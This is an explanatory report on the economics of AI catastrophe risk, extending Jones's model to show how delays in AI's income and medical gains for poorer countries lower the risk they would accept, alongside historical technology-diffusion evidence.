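# Delay in AI's benefits to poorer countries and the catastrophe risk a global planner would accept

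## Why the timing of AI's gains matters for the risk a country accepts

Advanced artificial intelligence may bring faster economic growth and better medicine, but many of the researchers who build it warn that it could also end human life. Economists treat the decision to deploy it as a gamble with some probability of catastrophe, in which the gains follow if the catastrophe does not happen. A catastrophe that kills everyone would strike every country at once, whereas higher incomes and longer lives may reach poor countries years or decades after rich ones.

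In a hypothetical example, two countries have equal populations, and a company in one of them, the developer country, deploys an advanced AI system. There is a 4% chance that the system kills everyone in both countries that day. If it does not, incomes and health start to improve at once in the developer country and 20 years later in the other, the late country. People in the late country have faced the same risk for a smaller benefit, and some of them die before it arrives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) models this trade-off for a single population and assumes a death rate of 1% a year. At that rate, about 18 of every 100 people alive in the late country on deployment day would die of ordinary causes before the gains arrived.

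### Weighing the gamble

In this kind of analysis, welfare is the total well-being of everyone in a country over time. *Expected welfare* is the average welfare across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Jones sets the welfare of the dead at zero, so a 4% *catastrophe risk* (the probability that deploying AI kills everyone) reduces the welfare people would have had with AI by 4%. Suppose, using made-up figures, that each country's welfare without AI is 100, and that AI would raise the developer country's welfare to 105 if nobody dies. Expected welfare with AI is then 96% of 105, or 100.8, so the gamble is just worth taking.

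If the risk had been 6%, the same sum would have been 98.7, and the gamble would have been a bad one. The *risk cutoff*, which is the highest catastrophe risk at which deploying AI still raises expected welfare, lies between these two risks. For the developer country it is about 4.8%. We can calculate the cutoff without knowing how dangerous AI is, then compare it with any estimate of that danger.

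The late country's risk cutoff is lower than the developer country's because of *discounting*. Economists give less weight to future benefits, partly because people are impatient and partly because the population changes, as some people now alive will die before the benefits arrive and others will be born. The *effective discount rate* combines these effects in one number. At 2% a year, the rate in Jones's baseline, a benefit that starts 20 years from now counts for about 67% of the same benefit starting today. The late country's gain of 5 shrinks to 3.35, and its risk cutoff falls to about 3.2%. At the actual risk of 4%, its expected welfare drops to 99.2, which makes deployment a bad bet for the late country even though it is a good bet for the developer country.

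The harm from a delay depends heavily on the discount rate. After a 20-year wait, the late country would keep about 82% of the value of its gains at a rate of 1% a year, but only about 37% at 5%. Someone who cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present will therefore see little harm in the wait itself, but will also put a heavy weight on all the later generations that a catastrophe would prevent from existing.

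The *diminishing value of extra consumption* complicates the comparison, because real late-adopting countries are mostly poor. An additional $1,000 a year matters far more to someone who lives on $1,000 than to someone who lives on $40,000, roughly the average in the United States by Jones's figures. The *curvature of utility* measures how fast this value falls. In the mildest case that Jones considers in detail, logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 is worth as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000. With stronger curvature, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare has an upper limit no matter how much consumption grows. Stronger curvature also makes waiting more harmful. A country whose consumption grows by 2% a year without AI will be almost 50% richer after 20 years, and its people will then benefit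 less from whatever AI adds. The 67% in the example leaves out this effect.

What people stand to lose also varies with income. The *value of a year of life* is its worth to a person, measured in years of that person's own consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American, based on a value of roughly $250,000 for a year of life and consumption of around $40,000. Under the curvatures he concentrates on, this number rises as people get richer, and he infers that people in the poorest countries would be more willing than people in rich ones to gamble their lives for much higher living standards. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a plain-language account of his work from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, adds the condition that poorer nations could tolerate more risk *if* AI brings them large rises in living standards. The two-country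 example examines whether and when it does.

Longer lives are much less subject to diminishing value than higher incomes are. Jones describes reductions in ordinary mortality as "in the same units" as catastrophe risk, since both concern the chance of being alive. A delay in medical gains may therefore change the risk cutoff more than an equally long delay in income gains.

A *global planner* is an imagined decision-maker who adds up the expected welfare of people in all countries and asks whether the total rises. If the two countries have equal populations and both start at 100, the planner's cutoff is about 4.0%, between the 4.8% the developer country would choose for itself and the 3.2% the late country would choose. If the late country has five times as many people as the developer country, the planner's cutoff falls to about 3.5%.

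The planner also needs to measure which countries lose at a given level of risk. A country's *net risk burden* is its expected loss from the catastrophe minus its expected gain from AI, as a share of its welfare without AI. A positive burden means the country is worse off in expectation, and the burden is zero at the risk cutoff. The table gives the burden at a catastrophe risk of 4%. The last row is for a case in which AI is eventually worth twice as much to people in the late country because they are poorer.

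| Country | Gain if nobody dies, valued at deployment | Risk cutoff | Net risk burden at 4% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer country, no delay | 5.0 | 4.8% | −0.8% |
| Late country, 20-year delay, same eventual gain | 3.35 | 3.2% | +0.8% |
| Late country, 20-year delay, twice the eventual gain | 6.7 | 6.3% | −2.4% |

*Illustrative arithmetic with welfare without AI set at 100 and an effective discount rate of 2%.*

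In the last row, the late country would accept more risk than the developer country despite the wait, and the planner's cutoff rises to about 5.5% if the two populations are equal. At this discount rate, an eventual gain about one and a half times as large offsets a 20-year delay.

### Arrival, use and benefit

"Twenty years later" needs a more careful definition, because people who discuss the spread of technology often confuse three dates: when a technology first arrives in a country, when people there come to use it heavily, and when it starts to raise incomes or lengthen lives.

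The *adoption lag* is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. It includes the time that rich countries themselves needed, so an average adoption lag of 45 years would not mean that poor countries trail rich ones by 45 years. *Intensity of use* is how heavily a country uses a technology once it has arrived, relative to rich countries. The *usage lag* expresses the gap in intensity as the number of years since the United States used the technology as heavily as the country does now.

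The risk calculation depends on the *delay*, the number of years by which AI's gains reach a country later than they reach the *frontier economies*. These are the rich and technologically leading countries where companies develop AI and first put it to productive use. AI can become available in a country many years before it produces gains there. Suppose a chatbot becomes available in a frontier economy this year and in a poor country next year, but firms see higher output 8 years from now in the frontier economy and 28 years from now in the poor country. The delay is then 20 years, even though the chatbot reached the poor country only one year later.

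Technology has reached poorer places before without being put to good use. *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), a United Nations Development Programme article on AI and inequality in Asia and the Pacific, describes how the One Laptop per Child initiative delivered computers to places that lacked trained teachers, good local content and reliable connections. Children often left the machines unused or misused them. The article describes the same danger for AI in a region where about a quarter of people are offline and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic calculation in a spreadsheet. These figures show obstacles to using AI but do not by themselves give the delay in years.

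Heavy use of AI can also come well before any benefit. Jones notes, from earlier work on electricity and information technology, that growth may slow at first while organisations reorganise around a new technology. This affects rich countries too. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion piece in an Indian business newspaper, observes that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly even as the best systems solve open problems in mathematics. Its writer still cannot get a bank's chatbot to sort out a funds transfer. Slow adoption in the frontier economies pushes back the gains for everyone, but it lengthens the lag between rich and poor countries only if poor countries' gains are pushed back further.

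In some cases, a poor country may benefit from AI without using it. If researchers in a frontier economy use AI to discover a vaccine, clinics in the poor country can give it to patients. The delay then depends on prices, health budgets and supply chains, and hardly at all on how many people in the country use AI. Income gains and medical gains may therefore have different delays, so a single number for both would be misleading.

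### The debate in 2026

AI developers now discuss the danger in public. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that the risks to cybersecurity were already real, that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind". Many of these harms would not kill everyone, so the catastrophe in the two-country example is narrower than what developers usually mean by catastrophic risk. By late November he was arguing that good choices could make the risks very small but never "precisely zero" (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Axios).

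*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, objects to the seemingly precise probabilities that people attach to an AI catastrophe and calls for a closer look at how one would happen. Its writers claim no special expertise in AI, but their complaint about false precision is reasonable. It applies more to estimates of the actual risk than to a risk cutoff, which does not depend on those estimates.

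Few countries develop frontier AI. In a passage from his 30 November essay, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that the leading American companies are a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Decisions made in the United States and China therefore set the risk for everyone else. In *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa, two commentators in India, ask why companies that compete for capital should largely decide how fast to proceed. They are concerned with democratic control over companies, but most of the world's people face the further difficulty that these companies answer to another country's government.

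Some developers have asked for a slower pace. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Its stated reason is that every company and country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic has since postponed the first main stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. On the day Amodei explained that decision, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI should become relative to people, but insisted it was imperative to keep building smarter systems.

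A pause of this sort postpones both the danger and the gains of deployment, for rich and poor countries alike, and it may reduce the danger if developers use the time well. Jones remarks that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. By contrast, the delay that poor countries face in the two-country example postpones only their gains and leaves the danger unchanged.

### Two claims

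The example suggests two claims, which are easy to confuse.

A longer delay lowers a country's risk cutoff, the highest catastrophe risk it would accept, if the gains are positive from the start, people discount the future, and nothing but the waiting time changes. With the date of deployment, the catastrophe risk and the eventual size of the gains fixed, later gains are worth less, so the cutoff falls. In practice, delay may change other things too. A country that gets AI late may get a cheaper and better version and avoid some early mistakes. UNDP expects the disruption from AI, including job losses, to fall most heavily on the populations least prepared for it, and where disruption comes before benefit, some waiting could help.

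The other claim is that delay puts the global planner's cutoff below the developer country's. This claim compares different populations. In the example, it was true when both countries stood to gain equally in the end and false when the late country stood to gain twice as much. Whether it holds depends on the length of the delay, the discount rate, how much more an extra dollar or an extra year of life expectancy does for poorer people, how those people value risks to their own lives, and how the planner weighs a life in one country against a life in another. The example assumed an answer to the last of these by starting both countries at 100.

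## How delay changes the risk one country would accept

In the two-country example, AI's gain was a made-up 5% of welfare, and waiting reduced it only through discounting. Jones's model, published in final form as *The AI Dilemma* (*American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), shows where such a gain would come from and how much of it would remain after a wait. In the main model, a single population chooses once between using advanced AI and never using it. Choosing AI brings an immediate, one-time chance that everyone dies. If everyone survives, consumption grows faster than before and, in some versions, people also live longer.

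### How Jones calculates the cutoff

Jones uses a standard formula for the well-being that a person gets from a year in which they consume an amount *c*:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here γ is the curvature of utility, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death, which has a utility of zero. Jones sets the average American's consumption today at 1 and chooses ū so that a year of life is worth 6 years of that person's consumption. When γ is 2, ū is 7 and the formula simplifies to 7 − 1/c. An average American then gets 6 units of well-being a year, and someone who consumes twice as much gets 6.5. Economic growth shrinks 1/c, so it can bring well-being closer to 7 but never above it.

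Welfare is the sum of these yearly amounts across the population, with later years discounted. Jones's effective discount rate of 2% combines a death rate of 1% with another 1% for impatience, net of births. At this rate, 7 units a year forever come to 7/0.02, or 350, for each person alive today. We then subtract the discounted total of the gap. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, so the gap shrinks by 2% a year. Discounting takes off another 2%, so the total is 1/0.04, or 25, and welfare without AI (U₀) is 325. If AI raises growth to 10% a year, the total falls to 1/0.12, or 8.3, and welfare rises to 341.7, a gain (G) of 16.7.

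At the risk cutoff, (1 − risk) × (U₀ + G) is equal to U₀, so:

risk cutoff = 1 − U₀ / (U₀ + G) = G / (U₀ + G)

This gives 16.7/341.7, or 4.9%. Growing five times as fast forever raises welfare by only about 5%, because an average American already has 6 of a possible 7 units. Jones's results for other cases vary greatly.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
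|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

*Risk cutoffs calculated by Jones, with 2% growth and a 1% death rate in the absence of AI.*

A curvature of 1.01 is almost the same as logarithmic utility, under which well-being has no ceiling. Jones shows that with exactly logarithmic utility, a society should accept any risk short of certain extinction for the chance of infinite consumption. He finds this unappealing and concentrates on higher curvatures. At a curvature of 2, well-being has a ceiling, and even infinite consumption raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1% because it can only bring people to that ceiling immediately. Halving the death rate has a much larger effect, but it makes the very optimistic assumption that medicine could double life expectancy, from 100 to 200 years in the model.

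### Postponing the gains

Economists extending the model have changed the timing of the danger more often than the timing of the gains. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider catastrophes that strike decades after AI takes over economic decisions, but they use a single representative consumer, so no country benefits later than another. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, studies a six-month pause in deployment that postpones both the danger and the gains and lowers the yearly danger by 5% or 10%. The pause's effect ranges from a loss of roughly 0.4% of the value of the future to a gain of 3.27%, depending mainly on the curvature of utility and the discount rate.

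Two other papers study similar problems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) concerns the release of open-weight AI, which anyone can download and run. It discounts the benefits that begin at release by how long people wait for them, but the delay comes from a decision about release. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives two competing states different levels of risk at which they would rather pause, but the levels differ because one state is ahead in the race.

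We have to extend Jones's formula to cover a country that shares the danger from the first day but gets the gains *D* years late. The cutoffs with a delay in the rest of this section are new calculations that Jones does not report.

Suppose the country continues to grow at its old rate, g₀, for *D* years and then switches to the faster growth that AI brings. Nothing changes during the wait, so all of the gain comes afterwards. When AI's gains finally arrive, the country is already richer by a factor of exp(g₀D), where exp means the exponential function. Its gap below the ceiling has shrunk by a factor of exp(−(γ−1)g₀D), and faster growth now has less of a gap to close. Discounting shrinks the value of the gain again, by exp(−rD), where *r* is the effective discount rate. Multiplying the two factors together gives:

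gain after a delay = G × exp(−aD), where a = r + (γ−1)g₀

risk cutoff = G exp(−aD) / (U₀ + G exp(−aD))

With a curvature of 2, *a* is 4% a year, 2% from discounting and 2% from ordinary growth. After a 20-year delay, the country keeps 45% of the gain, compared with 67% if only discounting mattered. The gain falls from 16.7 to 7.5, and the cutoff falls from 4.9% to about 2.3%. Each further 17 years or so of delay roughly halves the cutoff again.

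| Delay | γ = 1.01 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 10.3% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 years | 30.6% | 7.8% | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| 20 years | 26.5% | 5.9% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 40 years | 19.4% | 3.3% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

*Risk cutoffs for income gains alone, calculated from Jones's formula with 10% growth under AI, 2% growth without it, an effective discount rate of 2% and a value of a year of life of 6.*

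The curvature of utility affects the cutoff more than the delay does. A country with almost logarithmic utility and a 40-year delay would still accept about four times as much risk as a country with a curvature of 2 and no delay. At a curvature of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner describe as empirically reasonable, a 20-year delay lowers the cutoff from about 10% to about 6%. Higher curvature also makes delay more harmful, because ordinary growth then does more to reduce the value of what AI adds later.

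These figures assume that the late country starts its fast growth from its own income level. If it instead caught up completely after 20 years, reaching the income it would have had with no delay, the cutoff at a curvature of 2 would be about 3.1% rather than 2.3%. Even infinite consumption after year 20 would raise the cutoff only to 3.3%, still below the 4.9% for fast growth with no delay, so at this curvature no later gain in income can fully make up for the delay.

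All of these cutoffs use the American value of a year of life, and a lower value in a poorer country would raise them.

### Why medical gains fade more slowly

If AI halves the death rate as well as raising growth, delay lowers the cutoff by a smaller proportion. With a curvature of 2, and assuming that the income and medical gains arrive together, the cutoff is 29% with no delay, 25% with a 10-year delay, 21% with a 20-year delay and 15% with a 40-year delay. The 20-year delay lowers the cutoff by less than a third, compared with more than half when AI only raises incomes.

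The gain has two parts, which delay shrinks at different rates. Halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, because more people survive to enjoy later years. This raises the value of the ceiling of 7 units a year from 350 to 466.7 (7/0.015), a gain of 116.7 units. The smaller gap below the ceiling adds another 16.3. Each year of delay reduces the larger part by about 2% and the smaller part by about 4%.

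Ordinary growth during the wait does not make longer lives less valuable, so delay reduces the gain from them only through discounting. If AI halved the death rate and did nothing for growth, a country that got AI 20 years late would keep about 68% of the gain, compared with 45% if AI only raised income.

Medical gains and income gains may be delayed by different amounts. A 20-year delay in income gains alone would lower the cutoff from 29% to about 27%, while the same delay in medical gains alone would lower it to about 23%. A country's cutoff could therefore depend much more on how quickly new treatments reach patients than on how quickly its firms adopt AI.

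This conclusion holds even if life expectancy stays well below 200 years. If AI reduced the death rate by only a tenth, from 1% to 0.9% a year, the cutoff with no delay would be about 9.7%, twice the figure for income gains alone. With a 20-year delay to both the income and mortality gains, the cutoff would be about 5.7%.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) argues even more strongly that medical gains matter. He considers only people already alive and assumes they have an average of 40 years left. If a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it would then increase expected remaining life as long as the risk of extinction was below 97%.

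Adding a 20-year delay to Bostrom's simple model lowers the cutoff for acceptable risk only slightly, to about 95%. Although 39% of people would die before the treatments arrived, the survivors would gain a very large number of years. If life expectancy rose from 40 to 60 years instead, the same delay would lower the cutoff from 33% to about 23%. These figures are high because the model doesn't discount future years of life. Bostrom adds discounting in a later version, where he weighs an early launch against waiting for safer AI, and finds that it weakens the incentive to rush.

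Jones's figures for medical gains have a different weakness, which is that part of the benefit comes from counting additional people. He holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate permanently raises population growth. He addresses this with an example in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives for a fixed time. With no discounting, doubling their lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

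That answer still adds up people without any special aversion to losing all of them. Jones acknowledges that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, which many would reject. In the blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) tries several ways of valuing population. One gives less weight to each additional person, which lowers the tolerable risk from 30% in Jones's original to 8%. The blogger found that, starting from today's population, this figure barely depends on how fast the population grows under AI. The high cutoffs for medical gains therefore depend on an ethical judgement as well as on medicine.

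### The loss at a given level of risk

We can now write the net risk burden from the two-country example as a formula:

net risk burden = [risk × U₀ − (1 − risk) × G exp(−aD)] / U₀

The first term is the expected loss from the catastrophe, and the second is the expected gain from AI.

With a catastrophe risk of 3%, a curvature of 2 and income gains alone, the expected loss is 3% of 325, or 9.75, in every country. A country with no delay has an expected gain of 97% of 16.7, or 16.2, so its burden is about −2.0%, which is a welfare gain from deployment. A country with a 20-year delay has an expected gain of 7.3, so its burden is about +0.8%, a welfare loss.

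At this risk, the break-even delay is between 12 and 13 years. Longer delays raise the burden, to about 2.0% at 40 years, but it cannot exceed 3%, because if a country receives nothing from AI, its only loss is from the catastrophe risk. If medical gains also halve the death rate when the income gains arrive, the country with the 20-year delay has a burden of about −22.5%, which is a large gain.

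### Other discount rates, growth rates and kinds of risk

The main result, that a 20-year delay roughly halves the cutoff for income gains, depends on several assumptions. The table shows the effect of changing them one at a time, with the curvature kept at 2.

| Assumption changed | Cutoff with no delay | Cutoff with a 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Effective discount rate of 1% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
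| 4% growth without AI | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Catastrophe strikes 50 years after deployment | 12.9% | 5.8% |
| Risk recurs every year | 0.10% a year | 0.04% a year |

*Calculated from Jones's formula for income gains alone.*

A lower discount rate reduces the cutoff even with no delay, but it also makes the loss from waiting smaller. With a 40-year delay, the two effects nearly cancel, and the cutoff is close to 1% at either discount rate.

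Jones tests a still lower rate of 0.55%, with infinite consumption as the payoff, and gets a cutoff of 3.1%. A 20-year delay would reduce this to about 1.9%. If the death rate also halves, his cutoff is 91%, and a 20-year delay would reduce it only to about 90%. Someone who hardly discounts the future would therefore worry little about a delay in medical gains but would still worry about a delay in income gains, because ordinary growth makes people richer in the meantime.

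With logarithmic utility, patience can increase the risk people accept. Growiec and Prettner calculate the risk people would tolerate if AI raised growth to 30% a year. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1% increases this risk from 45% to 69% with logarithmic utility, but reduces it from 0.28% to 0.22% when utility has a curvature of 1.5.

Faster growth without AI makes a country less willing to gamble even if there is no delay, and it makes delay more harmful. If a country would grow at 4% a year anyway, as some economies do while they catch up with richer ones, *a* rises from 4% to 6%, and the country keeps only 30% of the gain after a 20-year delay. Houlden finds a related effect in a simpler version of Jones's model, in which people can switch AI off after a time. In the case that changes most, allowing for 2% growth without AI reduces the best length of time to use it from 37 years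 to 15.

The kind of risk makes little difference to the proportional effect of delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes "step" hazard, which stops when developers pause, from "state" hazard, which continues during the pause. The one-time risk in Jones's main model comes entirely from the step of deploying AI. A continuing hazard would add up over time, and a total hazard of *H* would give a 1 − exp(−*H*) probability of catastrophe.

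Suppose that deployment creates the same small chance of extinction every year, forever. This risk effectively raises the discount rate, because people are less likely to survive to each later year. A country with no delay would accept a risk of about 0.10% a year, and a country with a 20-year delay would accept about 0.044%. At 0.10% a year, there is a 2% chance that everyone dies before the delayed country benefits, and an almost 10% chance that everyone dies within a century.

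Delay has nearly the same proportional effect here as with a one-time risk because the two countries have almost the same amount to lose. The country with no delay would enjoy 341.7 units of welfare, most of which it would have had without AI. Changing the date of the catastrophe therefore changes the expected loss by a similar proportion in both countries. If there is a single risk that AI kills everyone 50 years after deployment, both cutoffs are more than twice as high, but the late country's is still less than half the other country's.

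Assuming a constant yearly risk is probably too simple. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that a constant risk makes catastrophe certain eventually, and that civilisation can survive in the long run only if the yearly risk falls towards zero. They argue that the risk could rise and then fall, because richer societies value their future more and are willing to give up more consumption for safety. If so, the most dangerous years might come while poor countries are still waiting for AI's gains.

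In Jones's simpler model, AI adds 10% to consumption for each year of use and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. With a utility curvature of 2, people should use AI for 4.5 years, accept a total risk of about 4%, and then stop. With logarithmic utility, they should continue for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones treats the years of use as happening all at once. If the 4.5 years passed in real time, a country 20 years behind would bear the whole risk before it received any benefit.

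Growiec and Prettner examine a yearly risk that grows as AI makes the economy richer. When the curvature is above 1, their planner would almost never accept this risk. Even if the risk levels off, the planner would tolerate no more than about 0.009% a year in the long run, assuming a curvature of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth. A late country would be especially badly off under these assumptions, because growth elsewhere would increase its danger long before it shared in the income.

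In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the same two economists find that people who face a risk of extinction become more impatient, and so have less incentive to invest in preventing it. If people in a late country react this way, they will value gains that are decades away even less, and their cutoff will fall.

### Why the value of a year of life matters so much

Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs are far lower than Jones's. In the example they emphasise, with a curvature of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth under AI, their planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most about 0.28%. (The paper's text gives 0.0028%, but its results table lists a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) With a curvature of 2, the cutoff is about 0.001%.

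The difference comes mainly from how they value life. Jones chooses the constant in his utility formula so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive, and set well-being at that minimum to zero. Their published cutoffs imply that people start with about 47,000 times the minimum. A year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption at a curvature of 1.5, and about 47,000 years at a curvature of 2.

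These values are hard to reconcile with the $250,000 that Jones uses for a year of life in the United States. If we put his value of 6 into their example and keep the growth rates, discount rate and curvature the same, the cutoff rises more than fiftyfold, from 0.28% to about 16%. A 20-year delay would roughly halve either figure, to 0.13% or 8%.

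## What two centuries of adoption records show

The delays of 10, 20 and 40 years in the calculations so far were illustrations. Nobody can yet measure the delay for advanced AI, but economists have estimated how long steamships, telephones, computers and other inventions took to spread around the world. Most of them use the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology dataset (CHAT), which Comin and Hobijn (2009) describe in *The CHAT Dataset*. It covers more than 100 technologies in over 150 countries since 1800, although the years and technologies recorded vary by country.

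Earlier research on the spread of technology tracked the share of potential users who had adopted an invention. That share typically follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. CHAT instead contains totals, such as the tonnage of a country's merchant ships or the electricity it generates. These depend on how many people or firms use a technology and how much each uses it. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (2006), Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find that the S-shape does not fit measures that include the amount of use.

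### Finding arrival dates from the shape of a curve

Records of a technology often begin years after it first reached a country, so its arrival date usually has to come from an estimate. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, obtain one from the shape of the curve that the country's use follows over time. In their model, a technology improves through a series of new versions. Each version adds a lot when a country has only a few of them and less when it already has many. On a logarithmic scale, use therefore rises steeply after the technology arrives and flattens later. Leaving out some detail, the equation is:

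log of use = country's level + effect of income + steady trend + b × ln(years since arrival)

The years since a technology arrived in a country equal the years since its invention minus the adoption lag. Use grows quickly at first, because going from 1 year since arrival to 2 adds as much as going from 20 to 40. If one country's curve is still steep when another's has flattened, the technology must have reached it more recently. Late arrival shifts the whole curve to the right, while low intensity of use shifts it down and keeps the country below the others even after its curve has flattened.

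The method assumes that the trend and the curvature (*b*) are the same everywhere, and Comin and Hobijn take both from American data. In a 2008 draft of the article, they illustrate the method with steam and motor ships, measuring adoption lags from the first American steamboat patent in 1788. They estimate that the technology arrived in the United States in 1813, in Argentina in 1868, in Japan in 1901 and in Nigeria in 1959. The lag was 25 years for the United States and 171 years for Nigeria, so Nigeria was 146 years behind the United States.

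Comin and Hobijn find that, across 15 technologies and 166 countries, countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention (47 in the draft). The lag was shorter for newer technologies. In the draft, it fell by about 4.3 years for every ten years later that a technology was invented, and this trend began long before computers or post-war globalisation.

In Comin and Hobijn's growth model, a country that gets every technology one year later than another is about 2% poorer, which is roughly a year's growth. On this basis, differences in adoption lags account for at least 25% of the differences in income per person between countries. The true share may be higher because, according to the draft, the method probably underestimates poor countries' average lags. These countries often lack usable records for older technologies, which tended to arrive slowly.

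### Years behind the United States

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *World Technology Usage Lags*, use a simpler method that needs no model of diffusion. For ten technologies in a sample of 185 countries, they calculate how many years earlier the United States had the same use per person. They calculate income lags the same way.

In 2000, China's income per person equaled that of the United States in 1894, so China was 106 years behind. Mexico was 60 years behind, and France and Japan were 14 years behind. But China did not need another 106 years to reach the American income of 2000, because it was growing faster than the United States had. In 1982, China's income had matched that of the United States in 1820, which put it 162 years behind. Over the next 18 years, it made as much progress as the United States had made in 74.

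In 1970, 32 of the 112 countries with data had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908, the year Henry Ford sold his first Model T. Countries more than 50 years behind in electricity generated too little to keep a 60-watt bulb lit for each person.

Usage lags were much shorter for computers, mobile phones and the internet, but this is partly because of how they were measured. The American series for personal computers begins in 1981, so the measured lag in 2002 could not exceed 21 years. About a third of the countries in the sample had fewer computers per person in 2002 than the United States had in 1981, so their true lag is unknown. In mobile phones, by contrast, 28 of 145 countries were ahead of the United States in 2000.

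Countries that trailed in one technology usually trailed in others, even decades later. Those furthest behind in electricity in 1950 were mostly furthest behind in computers in 2002. South Korea was an exception, going from 48 years behind in electricity to 2 years behind in computers. A usage lag therefore measures how far behind a country is at one date. It can be used to forecast the delay only if the country will progress no faster than the United States once did, and some countries have progressed far faster.

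### Earlier arrival but lower use

In the nineteenth century, new technologies took much longer to reach poor countries than rich ones. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) finds that this gap in arrival times has narrowed, while the gap in how intensively countries use the technologies has widened. The paper compares 17 rich countries, which it calls Western although they include Japan, with the rest of the world.

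The July 2017 version of their paper covers 25 technologies in 139 countries. The average adoption lag is 42 years, and intensity of use averages 47% of the Western level after adjusting for income. A poor country would be expected to have fewer telephones than a rich one because it buys less of everything. The 47% reflects only the shortfall beyond that, so the difference in telephones per person is larger.

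Adoption lags fell by about 0.8% in Western countries and by more than 1% elsewhere with each later year of invention, so arrival dates drew closer together. Relative intensity outside the West also fell, by 0.5% per year of invention. On the fitted line, it dropped from about 55% for a technology invented in 1820 to about 25% for one invented in 1980.

Comin and Mestieri then put these trends into a growth model to estimate their effect on incomes. The ratio of Western to non-Western income rose by a factor of 3.9 between 1820 and 2000. The model produces a rise by a factor of 2.95, about 75% of the actual increase. (An earlier working-paper version put the share at 80%.) In the model, late arrival accounts for half of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and lower intensity of use becomes the main cause in the twentieth. If intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial levels, the income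 ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

These simulations treat low use as a cause of low income. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito mention the opposite view, that differences in technology use may reflect differences in income. Comin and Mestieri adjust for income and do not use income growth to choose their estimates of intensity, which makes the close match more impressive. But they don't explain why intensity diverged, and bad roads, poor schooling or weak government could reduce both technology use and income.

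Other measures of use give a more hopeful result. *Technology and Development*, a working paper from the Center for Global Development, extends CHAT and mainly compares use per person. It reports strong convergence in consumer technologies, but slower and only partial convergence in technologies firms use for production. In *Five Facts*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4% a year, which would halve a gap in roughly 17 years.

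These results are compatible with a widening gap in intensity of use. As a technology ages, late adopters partly catch up with early ones in how much they use it. Comin and Mestieri estimate the gap that remains and find that it is larger for newer technologies than for older ones. The split between consumption and production matters especially for AI, since many people in a country could use chatbots at home while few of its firms use AI to raise output.

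### WIPO's newer estimates

In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, extend the same method to solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile networks. This brings the total to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They report an average adoption lag of 41 years and an average intensity in developing economies that is 53% of that in advanced ones.

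| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 43% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |
| All 31 technologies | | 41 | 53% |

*Estimates by Fink and colleagues. Intensity is relative to advanced economies; the percentages for single technologies other than 4G are converted here from the logarithms they report.*

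The new mobile technologies change the trend in intensity. For each later year of invention, developing economies' relative intensity fell by about 0.3% among inventions from before 1990 and rose by 1.2% among those from after 1990. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* presents this as a dramatic reversal caused by digital technology.

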